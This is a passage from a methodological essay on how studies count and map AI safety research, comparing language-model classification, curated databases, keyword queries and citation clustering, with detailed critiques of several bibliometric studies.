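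The model also assigned each safety paper one of 17 topics. Interpretability had the most papers (657), followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Only nine papers were about control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers. Five were about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. Two were about AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should consider.

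Both the sorting scheme and the choice of conferences shaped these results. The scheme keeps papers on fairness, truthfulness and explainability out of the safety class. ETO's rules, which usually count bias and explainability research as safety, would produce a higher total from the same 55,794 papers. The authors admit that the boundaries between their classes are fuzzy. In interpretability, for example, a paper on a model's inner workings may count as safety while one on explaining its decisions to users does not, although a single project could do both.

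Control, model organisms and AI welfare are rare for other reasons. The scheme lists all three as safety topics, so no rule excluded them. Either researchers seldom get such work into these conferences, or the model classified some of it under other topics. The model could choose only one topic per paper, so it may have put control papers under monitoring (53 papers) or scheming and deception (34).

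*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by the research group Arb Research, suggests that the choice of conferences explains at least part of the shortage. The review covers blog posts as well as papers. It lists 22 outputs on control for one year, more than twice as many as the conference count found in eight years. Control makes up nearly 3 percent of the review's links, which number about 800, but only 0.4 percent of the conference safety papers. The comparison is rough because Arb chose what to list and because control was hardly a research topic in the early years of the conference count.

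A better test would change one thing at a time. Regrouping the same conference papers under ETO's rules would show the effect of the classification scheme, and running the original prompt on workshop papers and preprints would show the effect of the venues. Both tests are feasible because the authors have published their prompt and data. They describe their results as a record of how safety is entering mainstream AI research and warn against treating them as a survey of the whole field.

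### Company websites and lists of organisations

AI companies publish some of their safety research only on their own websites, so someone mapping the field may prefer to search by organisation. This brings in reports that no conference has reviewed, but makes it harder to decide what to count. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke compared three companies by their blog posts. Finke said the biggest fault of the analysis was that it gave every post the same weight, although a post means something quite different at each company, and suggested using preprints instead, perhaps weighted by the number of authors.

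Even a search limited to three companies can miss papers. After Delaney and colleagues published their map of company research, a reader said it lacked some of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers and questioned how they had categorized others. They replied that the language model GPT-4o had assigned those categories provisionally and that they had since reviewed and corrected them. They also asked for links to the missing papers.

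Mappers who use a longer list of organisations have to decide which ones do enough safety work to include. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* included those that focus on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contribute significantly to it. A commenter thought that the analysis was missing dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work, and so probably underestimated the field considerably.

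University researchers who have no tie to a safety organisation are especially easy to miss. An older essay, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, made this criticism of counts that rely on the effective altruism community's own lists. Those lists also differed widely in size. By one count, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, while a Google Group on AI safety had 400 members. The essay also argued that some academic work on current systems will probably help to align more advanced ones, even if that was not its purpose. Whether to count such work depends on how AI safety research is defined, but reviewers who sample from community lists make that decision before reading any papers.

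### Databases and reviews from the safety community

Some members of the safety community have built databases of papers. Riedel and Deibel released the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* in December 2020. It covers work on transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could change society as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. They wanted to help donors judge organisations by their research and to give later projects a bibliography to build on. To qualify, a work had to be motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI safe and contain something substantive about that challenge.

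The motivation rule excluded good research on related problems. When a reader suggested papers by Dan Hendrycks, who studies robustness among other subjects, Riedel called them very borderline because he thought such work would probably exist even if nobody did research for the sake of transformative AI. Riedel added the papers, but guessed that they would be dropped from the next year's review as too concerned with near-term systems.

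It is also hard to tell from a paper what motivated it. In the same discussion, the compilers conceded that they could see a connection to transformative AI much more easily when authors spelled it out, as researchers at safety organisations tended to do. They tried not to penalise authors who left it unsaid, but admitted that they could do this only to a limited extent. They could therefore judge two similar papers on software verification differently because only one explained the connection in its introduction.

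Other people later used these judgements for a purpose unrelated to donors. *TAI safety research*, a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses Riedel and Deibel's labels to test text classifiers. A classifier scores well by drawing the boundary where they did, even in cases they considered doubtful.

The *Shallow review*, now in its third year, has a similar inclusion rule but searches a much wider range of sources. It defines AI safety as technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. Its search covered every arXiv paper on alignment, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter. It leaves out misuse, policy, strategy and AI rights, so a paper on AI welfare could be excluded even though the search covers the forums where people discuss that subject. By its own account, the review mostly captures work on problems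 already clear enough to write a paper about, and misses much that is at an early stage.

The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and some mistakes got through. A commenter from AE Studio, whose research the review covers, found three of the company's outputs listed under titles that did not exist, although the links were correct. A listed critique of its work also had an invented title, and its link was only a placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had introduced the errors. When another reader asked how much AI had helped with the writing, the reviewers answered that they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. These errors matter little to someone looking for an introduction to the field, but anyone reusing the list as data to map the field would need to check every entry.

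Newer databases rely much more on language models. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, the author had the model Claude summarise and tag every paper it confidently classified as AI safety, so borderline papers are the most likely to be missing. The author also planned to add forum and blog posts, starting from an existing dataset of alignment research. Reusing that dataset would save a lot of work, but the new database would inherit whatever the earlier compilers had left out.

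### A corpus of 200 papers

In 2026 two social science doctoral students took a more selective approach. They wanted a corpus that represented what practitioners regard as the canon of AI safety, and built it by hand. They began with landmark papers and added others that they found by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then checked the result against four reading lists:

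- LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety
- the recommended materials of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI
- the syllabus of a Harvard course taught by the computer scientist Boaz Barak
- the references in a textbook by Hendrycks

The corpus had 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors from 363 institutions. The students used it to draw co-authorship networks, which showed universities at the centre of the field. They also asked readers on LessWrong whether the data looked right.

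Several readers thought the corpus was too small. One pointed out that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had alone contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that adding the papers listed by similar programmes would bring the total to between 400 and 500. Another reader objected that the corpus contained what LessWrong, the Berkeley centre, Hendrycks and Barak treated as canonical, and that the students should say so because it shaped their conclusions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone had about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar, which would form a much larger and very different population even after strict filtering for relevance.

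The students replied that they had asked for comments because any hand-picked sample reflects somebody's opinion, and they invited suggestions of other people or institutions to balance theirs. They had considered numerical criteria, but feared that keywords would distort the picture of such a fragmented field. They agreed that they should eventually compare their results with a larger, less selective corpus.

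The students' defence works if the question is what a particular community reads. It is weaker for claims about who is central to AI safety research as a whole, because they found papers by searching for prominent researchers and then measured prominence in those papers. Adding more reading lists would broaden the corpus but wouldn't show how much the results depend on the lists. The students could test that by dropping one list at a time and redrawing the networks, or by starting again from the syllabus of a course on algorithmic fairness.

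## Searching by keyword

Keyword search is an easy way to narrow a database of millions of articles to a set that a few people can read. Because it matches spelling rather than meaning, people have to screen the results, and a single word in the query can add or remove a whole topic.

### How to build a query

Mappers usually begin with seed terms, words they already associate with the field. Some take these from surveys, as Roytburg and Miller did for *Mind the Gap!*, which used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Mappers then join the terms with OR, which matches papers containing any of them, or AND, which matches only papers containing all of them.

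A wildcard, usually an asterisk, stands for any ending. `safe*` matches "safe", "safety" and "safeguard", but not "unsafe", which begins with different letters. `align*` misses "misalignment" for the same reason.

Short word stems can bring in a lot of unrelated work. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed research on making language systems behave in socially desirable ways. They dropped the keyword "norm", and stopped reducing some words to their stems, because both produced many irrelevant matches. (A norm is also a mathematical measure of the size of a vector.)

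Dönmez and Falenska began with 37,260 abstracts from an archive of computational linguistics papers and kept the 1,089 with at least two keywords, a threshold they chose after checking a sample of 100. An algorithm grouped these by topic, and the researchers removed the groups that were clearly about something else, such as medical text or code generation. Three annotators then read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790 papers and found that 497 were about alignment, so more than a third were still off topic after two automatic filters. The final corpus was limited to papers on text systems with a social as well as a technical focus, which left 281.

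The two-keyword rule made the reading manageable, but it would reject a relevant paper whose abstract used only one of the listed words.

### The search behind *AI Safety for Everyone*

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh used much broader terms for *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two commercial indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, and finished on 1 November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or author keywords had to contain at least one term from each of three lists:

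- AI terms, including "AI", "AGI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "reinforcement learning"
- safety terms, namely `safe*`, `robust*` and `align*`
- terms for the stages of a system's life, from design and deployment to operation and removal

The third list probably excludes little, because it includes "system", `model*`, `data*` and `train*`, and few machine learning abstracts avoid all of these. As printed in the preprint, it also contains `decomission*`, which is missing an "m" and would not match "decommissioning". The misspelling can't have excluded many papers, because the other terms are common. A similar error in the second list could have removed a large part of the field, and the database would have returned fewer results without any warning.

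The first list has gaps too. It lacks "deep learning", "neural network" and "language model", so the query would miss a paper on protecting neural networks from attack if its abstract never mentioned AI or machine learning by name.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used snowball sampling, which follows citations outward from a few starting papers, to find influential work outside the two indexes. Their eleven starting papers included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a survey of machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The choice of starting papers affects the results much as the choice of keywords does. A search that begins with a survey of unlearning will probably find more unlearning papers than one that begins with a survey of fairness.

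After removing duplicates, they had 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from snowballing. They screened the titles and abstracts, then read the full texts of the papers that remained. At both stages they excluded papers that met any of three conditions:

- the paper did not focus mainly on AI or a directly related subfield
- its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms
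- its contribution applied only to one narrow domain and offered no wider lesson

Screening by these rules removed 86 percent of the papers the search had found, leaving 383. The preprint does not report how many of these came from each route, but the databases supplied between 266, if all 117 snowballed papers survived, and 383, if none did. The precision of the database search, judged by the reviewers' own rules, was therefore between 10 and 14 percent. The readers' decisions shaped the corpus at least as much as the query did, and the preprint does not report how often two readers agreed.

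The query also seems too broad to have returned only 2,666 records. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted 34,617 papers from 2020 to 2023. If the two databases held all of these and one in twelve matched the query, those conferences alone would have supplied about 2,900 papers, and the databases cover far more than ten conferences. The preprint mentions no date limit, subject filter or cap on results that would explain the difference. If the reviewers looked only at each database's top-ranked results, its ranking formula would have affected what counted as AI safety. Anyone who reran the printed query would probably get a much larger set and could not tell which part of it to screen.

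### What the word "robust" added

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks in their papers into eight types and allowed a paper to have more than one.

| Type of risk | Times assigned |
|---|---:|
| Noise and outliers | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring | 72 |
| System misspecification | 66 |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 |
| Adversarial attack | 49 |
| Non-stationary distribution | 47 |
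| Undesirable behaviour | 20 |

The largest type covers models that perform badly when their data contain errors or unusual values. Statisticians have long used "robust" for methods that cope with such data, whether or not a mistake could hurt anyone. A map of terms from the abstracts shows the same influence, as it includes two methods that few people would name as central topics in AI safety. These are support vector machines, an older method of sorting items into classes, and robust extreme learning machines, simple neural networks that train only their final layer.

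The map also includes "food safety", "smart grid" and "pharmacovigilance". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say the map covers the selected papers and includes only terms that appear in at least ten papers. So at least ten papers mentioning food safety must have passed a screen that excluded narrow applications, unless the map covers a larger set of papers.

"Safe" can also have a technical meaning. In "safe semi-supervised learning", it means that a model trained with added unlabelled data will be no less accurate than one trained on the labelled data alone. The review cites three papers on this method.

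If the second list had contained only `safe*` and `align*`, papers that matched only through `robust*` would have dropped out. The examples cited by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest which topics would have shrunk. Of the seven papers on noise and outliers, six have "robust" or "robustness" in the title, and none has a word beginning with "safe" or "align". Of the seven on unsafe exploration, four have "safe" or "safety" in the title and two have "robust". None of the eight on lack of monitoring has "robust" in the title. Research on noisy data would probably have shrunk most, followed by some work on adversarial attacks and changing data. Research on safe exploration would have shrunk less, and interpretability, which the review places under monitoring, might have shrunk very little.

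This check uses only a few titles, and a paper with "robust" in its title may mention safety in its abstract. But losing 39 of the 110 noise papers, and no monitoring papers, would be enough to make lack of monitoring the largest type. The annotated papers are now public, so anyone can count exactly how many contain `robust*` but neither of the other two terms. The snowballed papers would have to stay in, since the query did not select them. Testing an extra term, such as `catastroph*`, would take much longer because someone would have to screen all the new papers it found.

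*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) later kept the 383 papers and added 1,397 from the websites of 35 safety organisations and individual researchers, using the same inclusion rules. In this larger corpus, which relied less on keywords, system misspecification became the most common risk, ahead of noise and outliers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the keyword query, because the new papers run to July 2025 and one of the two researchers relabelled everything under a more detailed scheme.

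Yu and colleagues searched arXiv for safety benchmarks with a query that included "adversarial" but not "robust". It would find a paper on deliberate attacks but miss one on ordinary noise, such as mislabelled data, unless the abstract contained another of the search terms. The query also included "fairness", "bias" and "privacy", none of which was in the query for *AI Safety for Everyone*.

### Is AI safety an extension of engineering safety?

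Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. They base this partly on four clusters in their map of terms. They compare the cluster on people, health and society with aviation and medical safety, the one on supervised learning with reliability engineering, and the one on adversarial attacks with cybersecurity. They link the fourth, on reinforcement learning under constraints, to control theory.

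Including `robust*` in the search explains only part of this conclusion. Without that term, the supervised learning cluster would probably lose much of its material and the cluster on attacks would lose some. The clusters on society and constrained learning would mostly remain, because their papers tend to use "safe" or "safety". The finding that few papers discuss extinction would also hold. Papers that directly discuss existential risk fall under undesirable behaviour, which makes up 4.2 percent of all labels. Excluding every noise label would raise that share only to 5.5 percent.

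But engineers use `safe*` constantly, and the second list has no equivalent term for catastrophe. A paper on "existential risk from AI" would not match unless it also used one of the three safety terms. The absence of forum posts also tilts the result toward engineering safety. The review shows that a great deal of published work resembles engineering safety, but its design could not show what share of the whole field does.

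Work can also resemble safety engineering without having developed from it. A reliability engineer would recognise what a classifier that tolerates bad data does, but its inventor may never have read any safety engineering. Some safety engineers would dispute the comparison. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI researchers often confuse safety with whether a system does what its makers intended. A system can meet well-meant specifications and still cause harm. On that view, a model made more accurate on noisy data may still be unsafe to use.

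Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their search stopped in November 2023, that it covered few preprints and no forum discussions, and that snowballing made up for only some of the missing preprints. They also accept that adding their own keywords to papers introduced some bias, but think the effect on their conclusions is minimal with 383 papers. A large number of papers reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it does not correct a consistent one, such as an annotator always reading "robust" as a sign of safety.

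Kasirzadeh (2025) uses the review in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* to argue for a broader approach to policy. Under this approach, laws could address observable failures without requiring legislators to settle arguments about superintelligence. Experts in software security, ethics and engineering would find it easier to work together. Companies would have measurable standards to meet, and people who disagree about the chance of extinction could still agree that autonomous vehicles should obey speed limits. Kasirzadeh recommends robustness tests for AI in safety-critical settings and a confidential incident-reporting system like the one aviation uses for near misses.

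Some people object that today's fixes will not work on superintelligent systems. Kasirzadeh replies that aircraft inspection developed over decades as people learned from failures. This reply is less convincing if the first serious failure could be unrecoverable, as many people who focus on extinction fear. Others say that talk of extinction attracts attention and money to important problems. Kasirzadeh agrees that focus has value, but thinks it does harm when it crowds out other research or makes the public distrust AI governance.

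The paper counts show that many researchers already work on everyday failures, but they do not measure how much harm each kind of failure could do. A legislator could therefore accept every figure in the review and still prioritize rare catastrophes.

### Searches from 2020 and 2025

An earlier study, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), used 13 queries, one for each topic, which the researchers ran on Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar in January 2020. They adjusted the wording in Scopus until about 90 percent of a sample of results looked relevant. Interpretability and explainability accounted for most of the growth they found, and they judged value alignment most important in the long term.

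The researchers tuned their queries for precision and dropped verifiability, the study of whether people can check a system's properties, because no query for it gave clean enough results. Its absence from the map is due to vocabulary that is hard to search for, and isn't evidence that few people worked on it. The researchers also warned that some organisations had stopped publishing most of their work, which might explain the low counts for topics such as reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

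Even the accepted queries could return unexpected papers. The interpretability query matched any record that contained "artificial intelligence" and either "interpretable" or "interpretability". Fuzzy systems, which reason with degrees of truth, appeared as a keyword 929 times across the study's results, and genetic algorithms appeared 738 times. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Juric and colleagues took these keywords as signs of what safety researchers were using, but they may equally show that authors in older branches of AI often described their methods as interpretable.

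Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) used a much simpler query in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*. They searched Scopus for the exact phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI" and analysed 608 publications up to June 2025. Their keyword map included topics ranging from reinforcement learning and adversarial attacks to governance and existential risk.

| | Juric and colleagues | *AI Safety for Everyone* | Azmi and colleagues |
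|---|---|---|---|
| Date of search | January 2020 | November 2023 | June 2025 |
| Sources | Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar | Scopus, Web of Science, snowballing | Scopus |
| Query | 13 topic queries | Three broad lists joined by AND | Two exact phrases |
| Corpus | No total given; "machine learning" is a keyword 3,052 times | 383 papers | 608 publications |
| Prominent result | Interpretability drives growth | Noise and outliers are the largest risk type | Reinforcement learning is the most common specific keyword |

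Searching for an exact phrase avoids most of the trouble with "robust", but it can still return papers that match by accident. One of the twenty most cited publications in the Malaysian study presents a framework for explainable AI whose acronym is SAFE-AI. Another reviews ways to estimate the condition of aircraft batteries. Azmi and colleagues said they had removed unrelated documents, so they either missed these two or applied a looser standard of relevance.

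The greater problem is that the search finds people who use the label. The University of Louisville ties with Oxford as the most productive institution, with 25 publications each. Roman Yampolskiy, a Louisville computer scientist who often uses the term "AI safety", is the most productive author, also with 25, so he may account for the university's whole total. Google and DeepMind have seven publications each. Delaney and colleagues' map, which did not depend on the label, included 80 papers from three companies. Some of the gap arises because companies often publish in places that Scopus does not cover, but a ranking of institutions from this search would badly mislead a funder who wanted to know where technical safety work is done.

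### When the vocabulary changes

A keyword list reflects the language of its time. Juric and colleagues' 2020 list included "friendly AI" and "wireheading", but had no terms for jailbreaks (prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions) or red-teaming. Silva and Oduro found that between 2020 and 2025 safety research moved from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models. Someone who reused the 2020 list today would miss much of this newer work and might conclude that the field had stalled.

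Broad search terms stay useful longer than narrow ones. A paper on jailbreaks probably mentions safety or alignment in its abstract, so the query for *AI Safety for Everyone* would still find it. But the same terms also match papers on food safety and image alignment, which reviewers then have to screen out. Silva and Oduro cited this kind of ambiguity as their reason for having a language model read abstracts instead of matching keywords.

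A keyword's main meaning can change over time. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's web articles and publications and found a surge in "policy" in 2017 and 2018. Most of those uses came from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule an agent follows to choose its actions. The word came to refer mainly to governance only later. Someone who searched these texts for "policy" to measure interest in regulation would mistake the surge for a rise in that interest.

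The meaning of "AI safety" has also changed. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* traces the term from early concern about hypothetical superintelligent systems to an umbrella term that can cover disinformation and cyberattacks. In their 2020 queries, Juric and colleagues paired "superintelligence" with "risk" and "existential risk" with "AI", and placed both pairs under AI ethics, whereas many researchers now see existential risk as the subject that sets safety apart from ethics. In *The AI risk repository*, which collects 1,725 individual risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) warn that people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same one.

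A change in labelling can look like growth in research. Suppose researchers publish 500 papers every year on preventing harm from AI, and the share that use the phrase "AI safety" rises from 10 to 40 percent. A search for the phrase would find 50 papers at first and 200 later. Azmi and colleagues counted 38 publications in 2020 and 198 in 2024. Other evidence shows that the field did grow in those years, but their counts do not distinguish new research from new use of the name. Juric and colleagues searched for "AI policy" or "AI governance" and found almost no work on AI policy before 2018. Earlier authors may have discussed the same questions under names like "robot law" or "regulation of autonomous systems".

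Adding a new term such as "mechanistic interpretability" to an old keyword list will catch the newest papers but miss older ones on similar methods, which makes the topic seem to appear suddenly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that researchers have tried to look inside neural networks since the rise of deep learning, often under the name "explainable AI". A fair comparison over time also needs the earlier names, which someone has to find by reading older papers.

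## Grouping papers by citation

Authors who use different names for a problem often cite the same earlier work, so citations can connect papers that a keyword search would miss. Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexes, made this argument in 1955. His example was general adaptation syndrome, Hans Selye's account of how the body responds to stress. Indexers had no subject heading for the syndrome when Selye's paper came out in 1946, or for a few years afterwards. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, recount that Garfield traced 23 later articles that cited Selye, all in the same journal as his paper, and found that they did not share a subject code.

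CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* adds the practical reason that keyword queries take a lot of time to develop and maintain. But anyone who relies on citations still has to decide how closely linked papers must be to form a group, and which groups count as AI safety.

### Three kinds of citation link

Waltman, Boyack and colleagues (2019), in *A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications*, define three ways to link two papers.

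- Direct citation links them if either one cites the other.
- Bibliographic coupling links them if they cite the same work, and the link is stronger the more references they share.
- Co-citation links them if another paper cites both, and the link is stronger the more papers do so.

Suppose two papers on reward hacking come out this month and both cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Bibliographic coupling links them immediately because they share a reference. Direct citation links them only if one cites the other, and co-citation links them only after another paper cites both. Co-citation therefore leaves out recent papers that nobody has cited yet, as *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) points out.

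Three studies compared these methods, and each found a different one best. Klavans and Boyack assumed that a paper with at least 100 references usually covers one topic, so good clusters should keep its references together. Direct citation did this best with data from 1996 to 2012, although it had been a distant third in their earlier study of a five-year period. Waltman and colleagues judged clusters in cell biology, condensed matter physics and economics by the similarity of the papers' titles and abstracts, and bibliographic coupling did best. Sjögårde and Ahlgren (2024), in *Seed-based information retrieval in networks of research publications*, tested the methods against published systematic reviews. Co-citation was the best single method, but a combination of all three did better.

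The results differ partly because the tests measure different things. Waltman and colleagues argue that one citation measure is poorly suited to evaluating another, because both suffer from similar errors, such as authors citing a less relevant paper than they could have. By that reasoning, Klavans and Boyack's test may have favoured direct citation, since a review has a direct link to everything it cites. Waltman and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no perfect classification of papers to check any of these methods against.

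The amount of computation also matters when mapping all of science, because some methods have far more links to process. *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2018) reports that one large database contained about 600 million direct citation links, but roughly 30 billion co-citation links and 100 billion bibliographic coupling links. CSET used direct citation, which is a disadvantage in a young field like AI safety because recent papers have had little time to cite one another.

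### How an algorithm forms clusters

Once a mapper has a network of links, an algorithm looks for a division into clusters that gets a high score. One scoring rule is the constant Potts model, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, introduced:

score = sum over all clusters of (links inside the cluster − γ × possible pairs of papers in the cluster)

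A cluster of n papers has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs. Each possible pair lowers the score by the resolution parameter, γ (gamma), so a cluster improves the score only if the share of its pairs that are linked is higher than γ.

A group of five papers that all link to one another has 10 possible pairs and 10 links, so two such groups score 20 − 20γ as separate clusters. If L links run between the groups, merging them gives a cluster with 45 possible pairs and a score of 20 + L − 45γ. Merging therefore gives a higher score when L is greater than 25γ, where 25 is the number of pairs with one paper from each group.

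If four links connect the groups, the groups merge at γ = 0.1, where the threshold is 2.5 links, and stay separate at γ = 0.2, where it is 5. The papers and citations are the same in both cases, so if one group was about adversarial examples and the other about data poisoning, the mapper's choice of γ would decide whether the map showed one topic or two.

In *A new methodology for constructing a publication-level classification system of science*, Waltman and van Eck (2012) used a rule of this kind to cluster almost ten million papers. They also adjusted the links so that fields with many citations per paper would not dominate. They say a suitable value for the resolution parameter depends on what the classification is for.

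Modularity, an older and more popular score, compares the number of links inside a cluster with the number expected by chance, given how many links each paper has. As a network grows, the number expected between two small groups falls, so modularity can merge small topics in a large map. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov illustrate this with a ring of fully linked groups, each joined to the next by a single link. With groups of five and a resolution of 1, modularity merges neighbouring groups once the ring has more than 22 of them. Under the constant Potts model, they merge only if γ is below 0.04, however large the ring is.

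### The rule behind CSET's map

Toner and Acharya looked for AI safety research using an early version of CSET's Map of Science, which covers all subjects. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes how CSET built the map's clusters. CSET started with about 55 million articles that had at least one reference and one citation, joined by 1.4 billion direct citation links, and grouped them with the Leiden algorithm. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) introduced this algorithm to replace the popular Louvain algorithm. In tests, up to 16 percent of Louvain's clusters had parts that were not linked to each other within the cluster, which the Leiden algorithm guarantees will not happen.

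The Leiden algorithm can maximise either modularity or the constant Potts score. Rahkovsky and colleagues call their version "modularity-maximizing" and report a resolution of 0.0001615, but they do not print the formula. Textbook modularity could hardly have produced their 224,000 preliminary clusters at that resolution, because it would merge even two equal halves of the network if more than about 113,000 of the 1.4 billion links ran between them. The resolution fits the constant Potts model or Waltman and van Eck's variant of it much better. Klavans and Boyack also describe that variant as modularity-based, so the wording does not settle which formula Rahkovsky and colleagues used.

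Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 resolution values and chose the one that brought the average cluster closest to a target of several hundred papers, so the setting was not based on the natural size of a safety topic. They also dissolved every cluster with fewer than 50 papers and moved its papers to the clusters they shared the most links with. A new safety topic with 40 papers would have been merged into a neighbouring one.

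A single cluster also contains only some of the papers on a subject. Rahkovsky and colleagues found that, on average, 24 percent of a review article's references were in the same cluster as the review. Anyone mapping a field as varied as AI safety would have to find and combine many clusters.

### Toner and Acharya's study

Toner and Acharya published their study in February 2022, using clusters from before a major update of the map in August 2021. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates ChatGPT and most of the safety papers in later counts. But they described their steps in enough detail for readers to work out how much each one mattered.

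They took their keywords from a 2018 post by safety researchers at DeepMind, a list of research topics for a fellowship run by the funder Open Philanthropy, a literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and the papers cited in these three documents. The final list had 25 terms: ten for robustness, nine for reward learning, three for interpretability and three general ones, such as "superintelligence".

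They next looked for clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers contained a keyword and at least 50 percent were about AI. Forty-two clusters passed. For each of these they read 20 to 30 recent titles and dropped the clusters that were mainly about something else, such as electronic health records or spelling correction. (One of the robustness keywords was "error correction", which may be how the spelling papers got in.)

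This left 13 clusters. Toner and Acharya read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers from each and estimated the share that were relevant to within about 10 percentage points. They kept the eight clusters where the share was at least 40 percent.

| Topic | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
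| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoor attacks | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
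| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The last two clusters have two estimates because the main text and the appendix disagree.

The eight clusters held 15,197 papers. Toner and Acharya compared this with the more than 1.9 million papers in all clusters that were at least half about AI. The ratio is about 0.8 percent, and they concluded that safety might make up less than 1 percent of AI research.

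That percentage also depends on which AI clusters go into the total. Rahkovsky and colleagues counted only clusters with at least 20 papers in the latest year, and found 600 clusters with 1.03 million papers. If all eight safety clusters met that threshold, their papers would make up 1.5 percent of this smaller total.

The method's main advantage is that it finds related work that doesn't contain the keywords. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 papers on one safety topic, and only 60 contain a keyword. A keyword search would return those 60. Toner and Acharya's method would accept the cluster because 6 percent of its papers match, and would add the other 940. Reading a sample then guards against clusters in which the other papers are about something else. Toner and Acharya concede that the result still depends considerably on the keywords, because nobody reads a sample from a cluster that the keywords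 miss.

They also searched with Chinese translations of the keywords and found no further clusters. They took this to mean that Chinese researchers either published in English or cited enough English-language work to appear in the same clusters. Their choice of topics still affected how active China appeared. Chinese output on robustness grew rapidly between 2018 and 2020, but on interpretability the United States led, with the European Union a close second and China much further behind.

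### What fell outside the eight clusters

DeepMind's description of robustness named three problems, including "distributional shift", which occurs when a system receives data unlike its training data. Toner and Acharya used the other two as keywords but left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the term across many areas of machine learning. Their keywords included "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security". A cluster on distributional shift could qualify only if at least 5 percent of its papers contained another term on the list.

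The missing term may help explain why adversarial examples dominated the robustness results. Toner and Acharya suggested that the topic's prestige might have led researchers to neglect related problems, but Toner and Acharya's choice of keywords could also have produced some of this pattern. When ETO later looked for prominent safety clusters in a newer version of the map, the ones it highlighted included a cluster on out-of-distribution detection, or recognising inputs that differ from the training data. Restoring the missing term and screening the extra clusters would have shown how much its absence affected the results.

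The 50 percent rule excluded a cluster that many safety researchers would have looked for first, because fewer than half of its 1,268 papers counted as AI papers. Its four most cited works were Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*. Toner and Acharya noticed the cluster while exploring the map and described it in an appendix. They judged 41 percent of its papers relevant, so without the 50 percent rule it would have passed their final test by one percentage point.

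The reason may be partly how CSET identified AI papers. Rahkovsky and colleagues used a model trained on arXiv's categories for artificial intelligence, machine learning and multi-agent systems, so it was probably less likely to identify philosophical work on AI. They also assumed that no English-language article from before 2010 was about AI. If Toner and Acharya's percentages followed the same rules, Kurzweil's 2005 book and Moravec's 1988 book would have been counted as non-AI whatever they contained.

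Much of the cluster was philosophy or futurism, so leaving it out fit Toner and Acharya's focus on technical research. But the cluster also included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical agenda that AI researchers wrote for other AI researchers. The map assigns each paper to a single cluster, so the agenda could not also appear with the research on robustness and reward learning that it discusses.

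Other safety papers were probably scattered through clusters on general subjects. For example, Toner and Acharya say that reward learning research that uses deep reinforcement learning might be in a large, general cluster on deep reinforcement learning. They took random samples only from their 13 shortlisted clusters and the one in the appendix, so they had no estimate of how many such papers there were.

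The AI clusters outside the final eight held almost 1.9 million papers. If even one in a hundred was relevant, that would add about 19,000 papers, more than the eight clusters contained altogether.

### What happens when the cut-offs move

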